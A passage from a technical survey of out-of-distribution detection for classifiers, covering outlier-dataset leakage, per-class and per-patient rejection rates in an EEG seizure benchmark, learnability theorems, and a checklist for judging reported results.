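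When training or tuning uses outliers, the test unknowns should come from different datasets, not just be different images from the same dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared the two kinds of test. They first fitted detectors on half of each outlier dataset and tested them on the other half, which is the usual check against memorising images. They then repeated the fit using only outlier datasets other than the one being tested. The figures are average AUROCs in per cent, for 11 ImageNet networks and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100.

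| Detector | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance score, nothing fitted | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Linear fit on 13 summary values | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Linear fit on all features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain from fitting all the features disappeared on new datasets. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than the one with nothing fitted, because it had learned to recognise particular datasets instead of unfamiliar inputs.

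This loss depends more on whether the detector has information about which known class an input is near than on the number of fitted parameters, which explains little of it. If most of the outliers are flowers, a detector with that information can learn to reject more inputs near the class "daisy", which does not help it reject unfamiliar vehicles. The 13 summary values describe an input's distances to the classes without identifying the classes, and detectors that used them had a much smaller loss. Fitting on more outlier datasets reduced the loss but did not remove it. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset, which is common practice, did no measurable harm.

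Pretraining can also expose the network to the unknown classes, as may have happened in the one-class tests on CIFAR-10. If testers cannot remove those classes from the pretraining data, they should at least measure how much of the test material may have been included in it.

### Rejection rates by class and by group

An average over the known classes can hide poor results for one of them, such as the digit 1 after training with letters as known unknowns. An engineer can therefore set a separate threshold for each predicted class, using the held-out known inputs that the classifier assigns to it. By the ranking argument, a 5 per cent rejection rate needs at least 19 such inputs per class. A difficult class then gets a looser threshold, so the classifier probably accepts more of the unknowns that resemble it.

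*A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, published in November 2026, checks rejection by patient as well as by class. The task is to recognise types of epileptic seizure from 15-second windows of EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). Four seizure types with at least 12 patients each are known, and four rarer types are unknown. In each of four rounds, the researchers left one known type out of training and used it as an additional unknown. They divided the patients with known types into training, validation and test groups, so that no known-class test window came from a patient used in training. For each score, they set the threshold so that 5 per cent of the known validation windows fall below it.

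None of the seven familiarity scores tested did well. On the rare seizure types, the Mahalanobis distance did best, with an average AUROC of 66.2 per cent, but its lead over the next scores was no larger than the variation between three random splits of the patients. On the types left out of training, no score averaged more than 58.3 per cent. One possible reason is that two of the four known types are catch-all categories for seizures without distinguishing signs, so they overlap with the others.

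The averages hide large differences between seizure types and between patients. AUROC on the rare types reached 78 per cent when generalised non-specific seizures were left out of training, but was between 48 and 55 per cent when tonic-clonic seizures were left out. At a threshold that rejected 10 per cent of the known windows, the classifier rejected almost none of the left-out type's windows for most patients and many for a few. The standard deviation of the patients' rejection rates was between 0.7 and 1.8 times their mean. GHOST had made rates more even across ImageNet classes, but here its rates were not significantly more even than the energy score's. However, one of the four comparisons had only eight patients and another had 11, too few to detect a moderate difference.

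Some of the apparent detection may be a response to new patients. For generalised non-specific seizures, the energy score's AUROC was 60 per cent on windows from patients absent from training and 51 per cent on windows from patients whose other seizures were in the training data. For focal non-specific seizures, it was 53 per cent in both groups. The researchers say they cannot rule out this effect for the rare types either, but their main comparison is partly protected from it because the known test windows also come from new patients.

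They also counted the overlap with the pretraining data, which included unlabelled recordings from 30 of the 206 patients. These patients account for at most 12 per cent of the known-class windows. One of the 17 patients with rare seizure types also appears in the pretraining data, but the recordings that contain that patient's seizures do not. The overlap is probably too small to have decided the outcome.

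The benchmark also illustrates a limit of thresholds set on known data. The validation set held about 2,300 windows of the four known types, but they came from at most about 45 patients, only three of whom had tonic-clonic seizures. The ranking argument assumes that a new window could equally well have been one of the validation windows. Windows from one patient resemble each other, so the rejection rate for a new patient may be far from 5 per cent.

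### What no training algorithm can learn from known data

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that better algorithms and more known examples cannot, in general, remove the need for unknowns. They define the risk of a classifier as $(1-\alpha)R_K + \alpha R_U$, where $R_K$ is its average loss on known inputs, $R_U$ is its average loss on unknowns and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Detection is *learnable*, for a given family of classifiers and collection of possible situations, if some algorithm trained only on known examples approaches the lowest risk in the family as the number of examples grows. The algorithm must do so for every $\alpha$, and at a rate that holds in every situation in the collection.

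Detection is not learnable when known and unknown inputs overlap and the family contains both a classifier that makes no mistakes on the known inputs and another that rejects all the unknowns. Suppose known inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 on a line, unknowns are spread evenly between 1 and 3, and a fraction $\alpha$ of all inputs are unknown. Accepting everything up to 2 has a risk of $0.5\,\alpha$, and accepting only up to 1 has a risk of $0.5\,(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the risks are 0.45 and 0.05, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ they are reversed. An algorithm trained without unknowns cannot estimate $\alpha$, so it must choose the same classifier in both cases, and no classifier is best for both. So if every combination of known and unknown data is possible, detection is not learnable for any family whose classifiers can both accept and reject.

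Even without overlap, detection is not learnable if every non-overlapping combination is possible and the family of classifiers meets three conditions. The family has a finite VC dimension (a measure of flexibility, finite for typical networks of fixed size), it contains a classifier that rejects any given input, and there is no upper limit on how many different inputs its classifiers can accept. Ordinary networks meet these conditions when the number of possible inputs is infinite. Fang and colleagues prove that detection in this collection is learnable with a large enough fully connected network only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Small colour images meet this requirement, since 3,072 pixel values with 256 levels each allow about $10^{7398}$ images, but no training set could be large enough for this to help. The theorem also assumes that the penalty for rejecting a known input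 is at least as large as the penalty for misclassifying it, whereas Chow's rule is useful only when the penalty for rejection is smaller.

The positive results need stronger assumptions. One result assumes that only finitely many distributions of known data are possible and that the inputs are bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single classifier in the family is close to optimal both on the known inputs and on every distribution of unknowns that might accompany them. Detection is also learnable, under mild further conditions, if the unknowns lie at least some fixed distance from the known data. Unknowns that resemble the known data often violate this condition, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detecting them is learnable.

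Switching to AUROC does not avoid the problem, even though AUROC does not depend on the share of unknowns. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility theorems for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* and conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies the case where the number of examples needed may differ from one situation to another. Even if the known and unknown data don't overlap and the family of classifiers is unrestricted, detection is still not guaranteed to be learnable, which disproves a conjecture from the earlier work. Detection becomes learnable if a gap of known size separates the two kinds of data, or if they don't overlap and either kind has a sufficiently smooth density.

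Suppose there is a gap, so that no unknown object weighs within 0.5 kg of a possible watermelon. Their algorithm can then accept every weight within 0.5 kg of a training watermelon. It will never accept an unknown, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all watermelons. Conformal methods cannot give this kind of guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the gap, and we cannot learn the gap's size from watermelons alone, however many we have. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties like this one.

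### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that scores based on features or logits do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution, and that adjusting the scores cannot fix this. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, and logit-based scores measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose.

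The evidence on features comes from a linear classifier trained to separate known from unknown images, but a real detector could not be trained this way. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 network, the classifier's AUROC was below 95 per cent on new classes chosen to be hard to distinguish from ImageNet's. A real detector must also be built without knowing which features matter. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one set of unknowns made detection worse on others.

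The paper tests logit-based scores on ImageNet photographs that contain several labelled objects. More than one label fits each photograph, so the network's prediction is uncertain and these known images look unfamiliar. The scores separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only about 60 per cent. Pictures of striped textures, though unfamiliar, got scores no different from those of known images. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of known inputs also accepted more than 60 per cent of unknowns on average.

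The usual remedies also have limits. Methods that measure uncertainty about a network's weights got worse at detection with more known data, because that uncertainty shrinks. A network that classified keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unknown" output trained on cups and skyscrapers, rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Models that estimate the density $p_K(x)$ directly don't solve the problem either, because the best decision depends on the ratio $p_U/p_K$. In one test, detection improved steadily as such a model was made to fit the known data less well.

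The extended form of Chow's rule supports the core of this argument, because its density ratio includes a quantity that cannot be estimated from known data. But several findings limit the argument. A non-linear detector might outperform the linear classifier by separating features that a flat boundary cannot. The linear classifier may also be too optimistic a target, because it was trained and tested on the same sets of unknowns, and Lee and Kang found that most of the gain from such fitting comes from recognising the dataset.

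These scores can be useful even if they measure something other than novelty. Dietterich and Guyer found that a network trained on more classes detected new ones much better, which is hard to explain if its scores had nothing to do with novelty. A user who only wants to avoid wrong answers may also not mind if the classifier rejects a photograph of several objects, because the label may well have been wrong for the user's purpose. The objection is therefore a reason not to treat these scores as general tests of novelty, but they can still be useful for a classifier that the engineer has tested on the kinds of unknown input it is likely to receive.

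*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* recommends deciding first whether a system should reject changed inputs or cope with them. For new classes, it describes adding an "anything else" class as the most natural solution, if the training examples represent the unknowns that will arrive. It calls that condition unrealistic in applications such as driving, where each unknown may be different.

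### Judging a reported result

1. Find the correct classification rate and the false acceptance rate at the same threshold.
2. Make sure that the researchers did not choose the threshold on the test unknowns.
3. Recalculate the share of right rejections and the share of unknowns among accepted inputs for the expected value of $\pi$. If that value is uncertain, try 1, 10 and 50 per cent.
4. Look for separate results on near and far unknowns, and give more weight to those that resemble the unknowns expected in use.
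5. Check whether the known and unknown inputs differ in anything besides class, such as the camera, the hospital or the patient.
6. Look at the unknowns that the classifier accepted with the highest scores. If many of them show known classes, the test labels are at fault.
7. If the method used outliers, make sure that the test unknowns come from datasets that played no part in training or tuning.
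8. Ask what the network saw in pretraining, and whether that included the unknown classes or the people in the test.
9. Look for acceptance rates by class and by group, with the number of independent people or objects behind each rate.
10. Compare the gain with the variation between repeated runs, and with what the largest softmax probability and the largest logit achieve on the same network.
11. If the result comes with a guarantee, identify the population it covers. A guarantee derived from known inputs alone places no limit on how many unknowns the classifier accepts.
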